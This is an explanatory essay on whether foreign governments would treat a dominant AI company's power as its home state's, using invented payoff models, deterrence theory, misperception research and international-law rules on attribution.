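# Would Foreign Governments Treat a Dominant AI Firm's Power as Its Home Country's Power?

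## What is the question, and why does it arise with AI firms?

When a foreign company has been strong enough to affect national security, governments have had to judge how far its power was also its home country's power. Artificial intelligence raises the same question about a handful of firms, most of them American or Chinese. If one of these firms pulled far ahead of the rest, other governments could work with its home country or against it depending on their answer.

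Suppose a company in country A has built an AI system that finds and exploits software flaws faster than anyone can repair them. The company could use it to break into most of the world's computer systems, including those of power grids, banks and defence ministries, but has not done so. The prime minister of country B learns about the system and has to act. She could telephone A's president or the company's chief executive. She could threaten A with sanctions, threaten to shut the company out of B's market, or offer to help A's government bring the company under control. Threatening A makes sense if its president can tell the company what to do. But if the president can't control the company and is as alarmed as she is, the threat will alienate the ally she most needs.

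The skill in this example already exists. In September 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, reported in its launch post *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. The test has only 41 tasks, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so a perfect score falls far short of showing that the model could break into most of the world's computers.

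The host state, Country A, is the country where the AI firm is based and whose laws bind it most directly. Every other country is a foreign state, whether a rival, an ally or neither. A dominant AI firm is one whose AI is so far ahead that competitors and most governments cannot match it or easily defend against it.

The prime minister may believe that such a firm's power is available to the host state (the extension view). She will then treat its AI much as she would treat a new weapon in A's arsenal, which points towards rivalry between A and B. Or she may believe that the firm pursues its own ends and may threaten the host state too (the separate-actor view), which gives A and B a reason to work together against it.

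Arms manufacturers seldom raise this problem, because a government that buys a missile keeps it. A closed AI model stays on computers that its developer controls, and customers, including governments, mostly rent access to it. The developer also tends to know more about the model than any regulator does. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that public money drove the research behind nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, whereas private firms now drive AI. The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI had passed $109 billion in 2024. Segal describes the leading laboratories as both indispensable partners to states and geopolitical actors in their own right, which is roughly the prime minister's difficulty.

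### Who directs whom

The prime minister's beliefs about the firm and its host state may differ from the facts. The state may direct the firm. Segal thinks this describes China, where the Communist Party sets long-term strategy and steers private companies towards it, even though their interests and the party's do not always overlap. The firm may instead choose its own goals and deal with its government as a supplier, a taxpayer and sometimes an opponent in court. Or the firm may have captured the state, meaning that ministers still sign the orders but the firm decides what is in them, so that the state serves the firm.

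From abroad, a firm that has captured its government can look like one that the government directs, since in both cases the two act together. The difference becomes clear when a foreign leader asks the president for help against the firm, because only a president who directs the firm can make it stop.

Even if a foreign government has a good guess about who gives the orders, it still has to judge whether the host government can compel the firm, whether it would, and whether it could stop the firm. These questions are easy to confuse, and they can have different answers.

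Compelling a firm means making it do something it does not want to do, such as using its AI to attack a foreign power grid. That probably takes the cooperation of the engineers who run the system, or people in government who can replace them. Stopping a firm can take much less, because a government can cut the electricity to a data centre, seize the chips or forbid sales. The US government tried both compelling and stopping a firm in its 2026 disputes with Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models. Michael Froman recounts in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* that the company refused the Pentagon's terms under threat of a law that could commandeer its model. A few months later, export controls amounted to a de facto ban on its strongest model, according to Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. This is limited evidence, because refusing a threat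 is different from defeating the law behind it. But the two events suggest that a host government might be able to stop a firm that it would struggle to command.

Whether the home country would compel the firm depends on its government's intentions, which can change with an election or a crisis. A rival's defence planners may therefore give those intentions little weight. If the government has the legal power and the practical means to take over the firm's AI, they may plan as though it will. An ally with long experience of that government has more reason to consider what it wants.

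The ability of A, the host, to stop the firm matters most to a prime minister who is thinking of offering help. Her help makes a difference only if A might succeed with foreign intelligence, foreign chip controls or a closed foreign market, and might fail without them. A doesn't need her help if it can easily stop the firm alone, and her offer is useless if A couldn't stop the firm even with that help.

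### Some terms from the study of power between states

Multipolarity is a distribution of power among several states, none of which dominates. Europe after 1815, with its five great powers, is the usual example. Segal describes power in AI as bipolar at present, with the United States and China far ahead, and says that the European Union, India, Japan and others hope to build enough strength of their own to make it multipolar.

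Balancing means building up one's own strength, or allying with others, against a stronger power. The United States and the Soviet Union fought together against Nazi Germany despite being ideological enemies. The essay *Will there be an AI hegemon* uses that alliance to argue that whether balancing works depends on speed. Threatened states tend to join forces, but they need time to notice the danger and set aside their quarrels. An actor that grows powerful faster than they can do this may escape any check. The essay applies this argument to companies as well as countries.

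In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe and provoke them to respond. Suppose A's government asks the company to search A's own networks for flaws so it can repair them. Much of the world runs the same software, so the list of flaws would also show A how to break into B. B's prime minister cannot tell which use A intends. She orders her agencies to prepare attacks as a precaution, which gives A a reason to worry.

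A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Even being the only country with atomic bombs, from 1945 to 1949, did not give the United States such an advantage. It could not push the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe or prevent the Soviet bomb test that ended the monopoly.

Fear of such an advantage can cause trouble well before anyone has it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if a state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Their argument applies to a company's lead only if that lead amounts to a bid by its host state, which the extension view affirms and the separate-actor view denies.

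### Where things stand in December 2026

No company is dominant in this sense today. The strongest models come from a few American firms, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Meta close behind on some measures. Their ranking changes from month to month and differs between tests.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that measures AI models, relaunched its Intelligence Index in October as a weighted combination of nine tests. Six models from five companies each led at least one test. One of the six, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was Chinese, made by the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. Three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 points, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and another Anthropic model at 59 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

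Ordinary users rank the models differently. On Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers, Google held the top three places in the week of 16 to 22 November, and Claude Fable 5.2 came seventh, as the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The best Chinese model came 22nd, with 1488 points to the leader's 1527. On the usual Elo scale, that 39-point gap means that voters would prefer the leader only about 56 times in 100. These votes measure taste more than ability, so they are of little use in judging who could break into a power grid.

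How far China trails depends on how the gap is measured. Epoch AI, a research group, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to about the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent. Later that month the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 on the new version of the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for the leader. Artificial Analysis classes Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, meaning that anyone may download it, although Moonshot had not yet released the files. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how hard the tests are. The best open-weight model was only 3 points behind the leader on the index's previous version, while Kimi K3.1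 Pro was 12 points behind on the harder new one. The best models that people could already download were 26 points behind.

For the prime minister's problem, the ability to attack computer systems matters more than general ability, and the gap in that ability looks wide. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government institutes jointly tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 and found it well behind the leading American models on offensive tasks. So the clearest lead in AI today belongs to the United States, where several competing companies share it. I expect this makes it easier for foreign governments to take the extension view, because "American AI" describes what they face better than any one firm's name does.

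These rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company could be further ahead with a model it hasn't released. Small leads may also grow. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra notes that the top companies have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. But if progress speeds up enough once AI does most of the work of improving AI, a company a few months ahead could soon have systems vastly more powerful than its competitors'. Police and armed forces might then depend on that company for protection, including from its own AI. Cotra thinks such a firm might even threaten the US military, while *AI Researchers Don't Understand the State* objects that forecasts of this kind treat governments as background to a contest between companies.

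Governments already face a weaker form of the question, because a firm can hold something that others fear or depend on without being dominant. According to Stan's *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), officials in Beijing are privately afraid of Mythos, a closed Anthropic model that China cannot access. At the June 2026 G7 summit, the AI companies asked for global rules while American strategic interests were increasingly shaping those rules, Li reported in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* (2026). That same month, the columnist Ross Douthat stated the extension view plainly in The Straits Times' *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026): if whole economies come to run on models that America makes and regulates, the US government will control the on-off switch. By July, both Washington and Beijing wanted a say in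 when the strongest models are released and who may use them, according to Li's *AI's new gatekeepers* (2026).

Both views come in degrees. A foreign government might think it likely that the host could take over the firm's AI in a war, and prepare for either possibility. It can also hold both views about different matters. B's prime minister might believe that A's president can order the company to cut off B's hospitals and banks, but that nobody in A's government has much say in how the company trains its models or how carefully it tests them. She would then negotiate with A over access, and treat safety as a problem that A and B share.

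ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of AI that could make it easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons. The article paraphrases him as saying the danger came from "certain nations and groups", which could cover both governments and firms.

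## How does a government's view of the firm lead to a joint check or to a race?

The prime minister of country B has roughly four options for dealing with the company in A. She can speed up B's own AI work, threaten or sabotage the company's, help A's government restrain it, or court the company directly, offering electricity, contracts and light regulation in exchange for access and protection. She can combine these to some extent, but A's government is unlikely to share what it knows about the company with a country that is breaking into A's data centres.

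Speeding up B's own AI makes the most sense under the extension view. If A's president can use the company's system against B, B wants something comparable as soon as possible.

Threats and sabotage also follow mainly from the extension view. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe sabotage that escalates from cyberattacks and the corruption of models to the destruction of data centres and chip supply chains. Their historical examples, such as the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, all concern state projects, and they leave open whether states have ever sabotaged private companies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual threats risk military escalation but would at least slow both sides down, whereas racing speeds both up. A prime minister who thinks that A is frightened too has an easier option and can ask A to cut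 the company's electricity.

Helping the host, A, and courting the company both fit the view that the company is a separate actor. Courting fits because B gains from an offer to the company only if the company can deliver without A's permission. But courting the company undermines helping A, because every data centre that B builds for the company gives it somewhere to go when A threatens to turn off the power.

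A's government can restrain the company or shield it from foreign pressure or domestic limits. If the government controls the company, it will probably shield it, as it would any valuable weapon. If the government doesn't control the company, it has a reason to restrain it but may hesitate, because a weakened company could leave A exposed to B.

A government can overlook the option of cooperating. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on rival railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built a railway, if Russia built one and if both did. He recommended building and never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

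Recent models of an AI race have a similar gap, because countries are their only players. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Suppose that going faster alone raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50 to 70 percent, and that finishing first is worth 100 points more than finishing second. Going faster then gains the country 20 points on average. If the added danger takes 15 points from each country, both go faster, although both would be better off if neither did. If it takes 25, mutual restraint becomes stable, but a mutual race remains stable too.

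Abraham and colleagues assume that countries set the pace and their companies follow, so they take the extension view for granted. If the company in A is separate from the government, A's president can sign an agreement to slow down and the company can ignore it.

In Barnett and Scher's scenarios, China's reaction depends partly on who runs AI development. In one, company boards run it instead of officials, the US government gives no overt sign of wanting to disempower China, and China feels no need to race or sabotage. Barnett and Scher assume this reaction and don't test it. They also expect the arrangement to break down once AI becomes important enough to armies and economies.

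### An example with invented numbers

The following payoffs to country B are invented to illustrate the reasoning. All are negative because B would rather the company had no such lead.

| B's choice | The host controls the firm | The firm is separate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race | −4 | −6 |
| Help the host | −10 | −1 |

If A controls the company, racing is expensive but gives B some protection. Helping A check the company is disastrous, because B has slowed its own work and shared its intelligence with the government that holds the weapon. If the company is separate from A, racing alienates A and leaves the company unchecked, while helping takes B only effort.

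Let p be the prime minister's probability that the extension view is right. Her expected payoffs are:

- Racing: −4p − 6(1 − p) = −6 + 2p
- Helping: −10p − 1(1 − p) = −1 − 9p

Helping is better when −1 − 9p is greater than −6 + 2p, which simplifies to p < 5/11, or about 0.45. She therefore helps at p = 0.4, despite a 40 percent chance that she is strengthening a rival, but races at p = 0.5, despite an even chance that the company threatens A as much as it threatens her.

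Helping earns her 5 points more than racing if the company is separate and 6 points less if it isn't, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 6), or 5/11. Anything that shrinks the 6-point loss therefore makes her readier to help, even if her opinion of the company stays the same.

Verification can do this if B's inspectors can confirm that A has switched the system off, or can at least find out early that it hasn't. If this raises the payoff from misplaced help from −10 to −5, the expected payoff from helping is −1 − 4p, which is better than racing whenever p is below 5/6, or about 0.83. The prime minister could then think there is an 80 percent chance that A controls the company and still do better by helping.

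Jervis makes the same point about states in general. He argues that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, so states that can survive a betrayal can wait to see what others do. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was safe on its island and could wait when trouble arose on the Continent. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and had to act sooner, because it would already be in grave danger by the time an aggressor had shown itself. A country whose hospitals and power grid could withstand a serious cyberattack is closer to Britain's position. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* accordingly lists resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive attack.

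### Why a joint check and a race can each sustain themselves

A's government has to guess what B will do. Suppose A's government doesn't control its company, and restraining the company is worth −1 to A if B helps and −8 if B races, because A would then have weakened its best AI firm just as a rival was catching up. Shielding the company is worth −5 either way, because A remains vulnerable to a company it can't control but keeps whatever protection the company gives it against B.

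If q is the chance that B helps, the expected value of restraint is −q − 8(1 − q), or −8 + 7q. This is greater than −5 only when q is above 3/7, or about 0.43. So even a government that fears its own company will shield it if it thinks B is likely to race.

B's payoff of −1 for helping assumed that A would try to restrain the company. If A shields the company instead, B's help is wasted, and suppose its payoff falls to −8. Racing is then better for B than helping, whether A controls the company (−4 against −10) or not (−6 against −8).

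This produces two stable outcomes. If p is below 5/11 and both governments expect a joint check, B helps, A restrains, and neither gains by changing course alone. If both expect a race, B races, A shields, and again neither gains by changing alone. The same two governments, with the same fears about the same company, could end up in either outcome. Doubts about A's willingness to restrain the company greatly lower the threshold for p. If the prime minister gives even odds that A would restrain a separate company, helping is better only when p is below 0.2.

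Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) give the general form of this result in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*. In their model, each side is either normal and prefers peace if the other side is peaceful, or bad and always acts aggressively. If each side's suspicion that the other is bad is below a cutoff, both peace and conflict are self-sustaining. If either side's suspicion is above the cutoff, only conflict is self-sustaining. Even if B were certain that A was harmless, B would still act aggressively if A mistrusted it too much, because B would expect A to act aggressively.

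Race dynamics may be harder to escape with AI than with nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives because the threat of retaliation protects it, and the worse a nuclear war would be, the more reason the state has to wait. In the paper's model of an AI race, waiting does not lower the risk of catastrophe, since a rival may cause one anyway, so the expected harm does not affect the decision, however large it is. Unlike waiting, helping a host restrain its company can reduce the danger at its source. Whether the model's pessimistic conclusion applies to B therefore depends on whether the prime minister has a willing partner in A.

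Shielding also changes what the prime minister believes. Suppose p starts at 0.3, and a government would shield its AI company nine times in ten if it controls the company and four times in ten if it doesn't. If A now shields the company, p rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.28), or about 0.49. That is above 5/11, so she would race even if A later asked for help. If A had restrained the company, p would have fallen to about 0.07.

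A careful government could correct for this. If hosts that fear a race shield their companies just as often as hosts that control them, shielding is no evidence of control and p should stay at 0.3. But the prime minister would have to understand how frightened A is of her, and governments are often bad at judging that kind of thing.

A could try to break the pattern by restraining the company first and letting B respond. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that taking turns generally makes peace easier, as long as the second side is unlikely to misread the first side's restraint as aggression. With the numbers above, if B helps whenever it correctly recognises restraint, A can accept up to a 4/7 chance that B misreads it.

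Governments could well misread each other's actions often. If A sends officials and soldiers to take over the company's data centres, they may be there to stop the company, but to B the operation would look like a government seizing a weapon. It may also become a seizure, since officials who can run the system can use it. B could more easily interpret A's intent correctly if A cut the electricity, because no one can use a system without power.

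Real people may also be more suspicious than the algebra implies. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, ran a laboratory test of a theory by the political scientist Andrew Kydd. He argued that two well-meaning states can always build trust by starting with a step that is small enough to risk but large enough that a hostile state would not imitate it. Participants did cooperate best when the first step was of middling importance, as Kydd predicted, but they cooperated much less often than his model implied, and low initial trust reduced cooperation more than it predicted. Governments have intelligence services and long memories that laboratory participants lack, but the result still suggests that a government might start racing at a p well below 5/11.

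### When a foreign state might attack

If B believes that A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, it may consider attacking first. Patell and Guest (2026) model this choice in *Demonstrating Restraint*. If B attacks, it loses c. If B holds back and A later uses its advantage to dominate it, B loses V, which is larger than c.

Even if A is restrained today, and has shown this convincingly, its leaders can change their minds or lose an election. Let a be the chance that a restrained A has turned aggressive by the time it holds the advantage. Holding back then costs B an expected aV, while attacking costs c for certain. So B holds back only if

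a ≤ c/V.

If domination would be five times as bad as war, B holds back only while it thinks the chance that A will turn aggressive is 20 percent or less.

Patell and Guest focus on the US government and give reasons not to treat US AI companies separately from it. The government might buy what it needs from the companies or become more entangled with them, and adversaries might believe the two are closely linked even if they aren't. But an adversary might also doubt that they are linked.

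The following extension is this reference's own and does not come from their paper. If A can dominate B only by using the company's AI, then A must both turn aggressive and control the company. With p again as the chance that A controls it, the condition becomes

p × a ≤ c/V.

Suppose that a is 0.4 and c/V is 0.2. If the prime minister is certain that A controls the company, the left side is 0.4, which is more than 0.2, so she attacks. If she puts p at 0.3, the left side falls to 0.12 and she holds back. So the separate-actor view can prevent a war even if B thinks badly of A's government.

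It is uncertain how likely such an attack is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They also give reasons why an attack might not happen: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a rival's programme, and the two countries leading AI development both have nuclear weapons. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

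The foreign government's response also depends heavily on how powerful it expects the technology to become. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that shares this doubt has little reason to attack over the company's next model, whoever controls it.

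*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* estimates that the absolute probability of war is low, but finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent one. Racing would then be more dangerous for B than the example assumed, because A would have more reason to strike as B came closer to catching up. If this danger lowered B's payoff from −4 to −6 when it races against a company that A controls, the threshold for helping would rise from 5/11 to 5/9.

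### Where the example may mislead

A company that answers to nobody could frighten B more than one controlled by A's government, even though the example makes a separate company look good for peace. A's government has embassies, treaties, voters and a reputation. It may also have nuclear weapons, but B has decades of experience with how it uses its power.

The attack condition above leaves this out, because it counts only the danger from A. Let b be the chance that a separate company would use its lead to dominate B. The condition then becomes

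p × a + (1 − p) × b ≤ c/V.

With p at 0.3, a at 0.4 and b at 0.1, the left side is 0.19, just below the limit of 0.2. If b is 0.3 instead, the left side rises to 0.33 and B attacks. Whenever b is larger than a, a stronger belief that the company is separate makes an attack more attractive. An attack on the company's data centres would still be an attack on A's territory, unless A agreed to it.

Some evidence suggests that people can fear a company in this way. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, reports on a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu offered readers a choice between communism and a future in which a few technology companies own most resources, then invited them to guess what society would look like if Anthropic controlled the world's most advanced AI forever. He wrote that he especially didn't want Anthropic to have that control,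 and that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone. But the reason he gave for joining the arms race was that other companies' models would develop and end his career even if he slacked off. This is one researcher's opinion, not Chinese policy, but it shows distrust of a specific company.

A company can also be less friendly to a foreign government than its own government is on one matter and friendlier on another. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for continued limits on sales of advanced chips to China (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). In the same essay he argued for a global slowdown, which he said would require China's cooperation. The next day President Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development. On these statements alone, a Chinese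 official who wanted a slowdown would have found more support from Anthropic than from Trump, but also a demand to keep China behind.

The host may also be too weak for help to matter. Suppose A's attempt to restrain a separate company works only half the time, and B's payoff is −9 when it fails. B's average payoff from helping when the company is separate is then −5, only 1 point better than racing, and the threshold falls from 5/11 to 1/7. So the separate-actor view favours a joint check mainly when the company is independent enough to worry A but not so powerful that A and B together would probably fail to restrain it.

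A rival may not want the check to succeed on A's terms. If B and A are old enemies, B may welcome a company that is tearing A's government apart. B could court the company, or stand back and use the time to build up its own AI. If B gained enough from A's troubles to raise its payoff from racing against a separate company above −1, B would not help at any value of p.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a related pattern, which they call subversion, in a model with two states. The leading state pauses because it fears losing control of its AI and thinks it will probably win anyway. The trailing state keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake. A's government has to fear this outcome when it considers restraining its company. Roussel and colleagues also find that both states pause if they think uncontrolled AI would be harmful enough,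 so even rivals might act together if a company frightened them enough. However, the model's only players are states, and each can pause its own AI development whenever it likes.

The example also has only one foreign state, while a real host would have to consider several. Two problems can then arise, depending on how many states have to help.

If A needs every foreign government's help, perhaps because the company could move its business to any country that stayed out, the governments are like the hunters in Rousseau's stag hunt. As Jervis retells it, the hunters eat well if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing, so each stays only if he trusts the rest. Suppose each foreign government is 80 percent likely to help and decides independently. The chance that all of them help is 51 percent with three foreign governments and 41 percent with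 four. A restrains its company only if that chance is above 3/7, or about 43 percent, so adding a fourth would lead A to shield the company instead.

If help from any one country would be enough, each may leave the job to another. Suppose all the governments are confident that the company is separate from its home country. A government that helps gets −1, the others get 0 if somebody helps, and everyone gets −6 if nobody does. If each government chooses its chance of helping so that it could not do better by changing it, given what the others do, two governments will both fail to help about 3 percent of the time. With five governments, each helps only about 36 percent of the time, and the chance that nobody helps rises to about 11 percent.

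## What do theory and law say about treating a company as its state?

B's choice between racing and helping depends heavily on how likely the prime minister thinks it is that A controls the company. A well-known hypothesis in political psychology implies that she will overestimate this likelihood.

In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Jervis proposed that governments tend to see the behaviour of others as more centralised and coordinated than it is. Officials see another government's finished policy but little of the bargaining, misunderstanding and disobedience behind it. They construct a rational explanation for the policy, even though they know such an explanation would not fit their own government's decisions. Jervis developed the idea in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*.

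One of his examples is the quarrel between the United States and Germany over Samoa in the late 1880s. Both governments wanted to settle it, but their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following orders and that the other side's actions were official policy, so each became more suspicious.

The agents in Samoa worked for their governments, but an AI agent might be run by a company. If an agent run by the company in A broke into a ministry in B, B's officials could make this mistake twice, first by taking an accident for the company's policy and then by taking the company's policy for A's.

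*Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect*, a chapter that Richards Heuer wrote for CIA analysts in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), warns them against seeing central direction everywhere. It adds that analysts make this error partly because evidence of blunders and badly executed orders seldom arrives in time to be useful, and often comes out only when officials write memoirs or governments open their archives. The chapter is weak as independent support for Jervis because Heuer based the book on published psychology rather than a count of the agency's own mistakes.

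Psychologists have mostly tested the idea on groups other than governments. Jervis mentioned that Democrats and Republicans in the US House of Representatives each tended to see the other party as more disciplined. *Left Threatened by Right* looked for a similar pattern among about 60 left-wing and right-wing Italians, but they rated the opposing camp as no more unified than their own. *Why we sometimes punish the innocent* cites earlier experiments in which people read too much into a group's behaviour only when the group seemed tightly knit. If governments behave like those participants, they will make the error mainly about countries they already see as a single bloc.

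A better test would take a random sample of incidents and compare what foreign governments believed at the time with what the archives show. The sample would have to include cases in which the other side really was coordinated. For now, the evidence for the hypothesis is mostly historical examples, which show that the error happens but not how often. The prime minister therefore has some reason to lower her estimate, but no good basis for deciding by how much.

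Jervis also doubted that officials would always gain by correcting for excessive suspicion, because trusting a hostile state may do more harm than unnecessary tension does.

### Reasons that involve no mistake

Suppose B's military planners correctly believe the company is independent today. Their new defences for the power grid will take five years to build, so they have to consider what A might do with the company during that time. If A has a 5 percent chance of taking over the company each year, the chance of a takeover within five years is about 23 percent, so the planners may reasonably prepare for one even though they don't expect it.

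The same AI model can schedule hospital operations or help plan an air raid, which makes it hard for other states to tell whether its use is civilian or military. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) uses the term "dual-use distinguishability" for how easily a state can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. When distinguishability is low, a peaceful state struggles to prove its intentions and a hostile one can easily hide them. A worried state may then treat the technology as military whatever its owner says.

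Earlier writers looked for the causes of this ambiguity in the technology itself. In an Oxford thesis, Kot argues that it also matters which country has the technology, and points out that the United States worries less about Taiwan's long dominance in advanced chips than about China's recent progress. Kot argues that foreigners find a country's technology more alarming if its government can direct private firms, and if its civilian and military industries are closely linked.

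The thesis tests this on American export controls against China. From the 1990s, Washington's policy was to allow sales for civilian use and refuse those that would directly and significantly strengthen China's armed forces. The policy worked only while officials could tell civilian buyers from military ones. Under Xi Jinping, the Chinese government tightened its control over business and promoted "military-civil fusion", a strategy for bringing civilian technology into the armed forces. American officials became less confident that any Chinese company was purely commercial.

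Kot traces the change through the Entity List, on which the US government names foreign organisations that face restrictions on buying American technology. The number of Chinese entries that cited military use in China as the reason rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 by March 2025. Listing firms one at a time left gaps, because a listed firm could buy under another name. In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole. When a government regulates by country, a single company can do little to earn separate treatment.

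The theory does not easily explain the 1980s. The United States supplied military technology to China then because both countries feared the Soviet Union, even though the Chinese state controlled industry much more tightly than it does now. Low distinguishability therefore seems to alarm a government mainly when it already regards the other country as a rival. Kot accepts that the effect depends on the historical period and that a single case cannot show how widely the theory applies. Other motives also affected the listings. Washington blacklisted the telecoms company Huawei partly to pressure China in trade talks, and the Pentagon removed the phone maker Xiaomi from a separate list of Chinese military companies after Xiaomi sued.

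A Chinese official who applied Kot's framework to American AI firms would get a mixed result. Washington has less power over its companies than Beijing has over Chinese ones, but Kot cites research finding that public and private institutions are more entangled in American defence innovation than in China's.

Foreign governments also have to worry about how a host state could use a company's ordinary business. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman observe that global networks for money and information often run through a few hubs. A state with power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, the chokepoint effect. They argue that the state needs both jurisdiction over the hub and the laws and institutions to use it.

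SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, is one of their main cases. The banks that use it own it, and it presents itself as neutral. The US Treasury nevertheless obtained its records after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after American pressure and a European Union order. The internet is another case. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) summarises them as arguing that the United States had a near monopoly on information flows and preferred exploiting it to regulating the internet jointly with other states.

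If B's hospitals and ministries run on a model in A's data centres, A may likewise be able to cut them off by stopping the company from serving them, or watch them by obtaining the company's records. Neither requires the company's engineers to carry out an attack, so A could have this kind of power over B even if it could never make the company fight.

This argument is weaker if the company can ignore A's courts, because the hub would then be legally in A's jurisdiction but A could not use it.

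### Companies as powers in their own right

Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, made the best-known case for the separate-actor view in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. Axios' *Treating tech giants as nation-states* (2021) reported his argument that it was time to think of the biggest technology companies "as similar to states".

His main reason was that these companies own and set the rules for the digital infrastructure on which societies increasingly run. Bremmer's *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* uses the aftermath of the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol as an example. Without any government ordering them to, Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump from their platforms, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that the rioters had used.

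However, nobody in power had told Facebook to keep Trump, and acting without orders is easier than acting against them. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* objected that governments can limit or break up companies, but not vice versa. Bremmer himself noted that companies' servers, data centres and staff are all on some state's territory. He also thought that some companies, which he called nationalist, ultimately serve their home states, so for those companies his theory agrees with the extension view.

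By 2025 Bremmer had changed the argument considerably. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he describes a fusion of state and company power. He argues that advanced technology had come to need state support, so some technology leaders who once hoped to escape the state now tried to capture it. He saw an American pole emerging, in which a handful of companies increasingly shape public policy, and a Chinese pole, in which companies serve the Communist Party.

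If Bremmer is right about the American pole, the prime minister can't expect much from calling A's president, who may depend on the company she wants him to restrain. But much of Bremmer's evidence concerned Elon Musk, who had spent nearly $300 million helping Trump win the 2024 election and then received sweeping authority over the federal government. Musk left the government within weeks of Bremmer's article, and soon afterwards he and Trump were insulting each other in public. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is also hard to describe as fusion. The American case so far looks more like a series of alliances and quarrels, and a foreign government that saw only one of them could easily misread it.

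### When a company's act counts as its state's

In law, attribution means treating a private party's conduct as the conduct of a state. It matters because B can demand compensation from A, or take countermeasures against it, only if A itself has broken an international obligation. Countermeasures are otherwise illegal acts, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that a wronged state may use to make the other side comply.

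The rules are in the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote these articles over several decades. They are not a treaty, but courts treat the main ones as binding custom. They start from the principle that a state answers only for its own conduct. Even a state-owned company has a separate legal personality, so its home state is in principle not responsible for what it does, as Baetens (2021) explains. Four of the articles matter most for an AI company:

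- Article 4 makes a state responsible for its organs, which include ministries, courts, police forces and local authorities.
- Article 5 covers a body that is not an organ but has legal power to exercise governmental authority, such as a company that runs a prison. An AI company that decided visa applications for A would come under this article, but only for its visa decisions.
- Article 8 covers anyone who acts on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
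- Article 11 covers conduct that a state afterwards acknowledges and adopts as its own.

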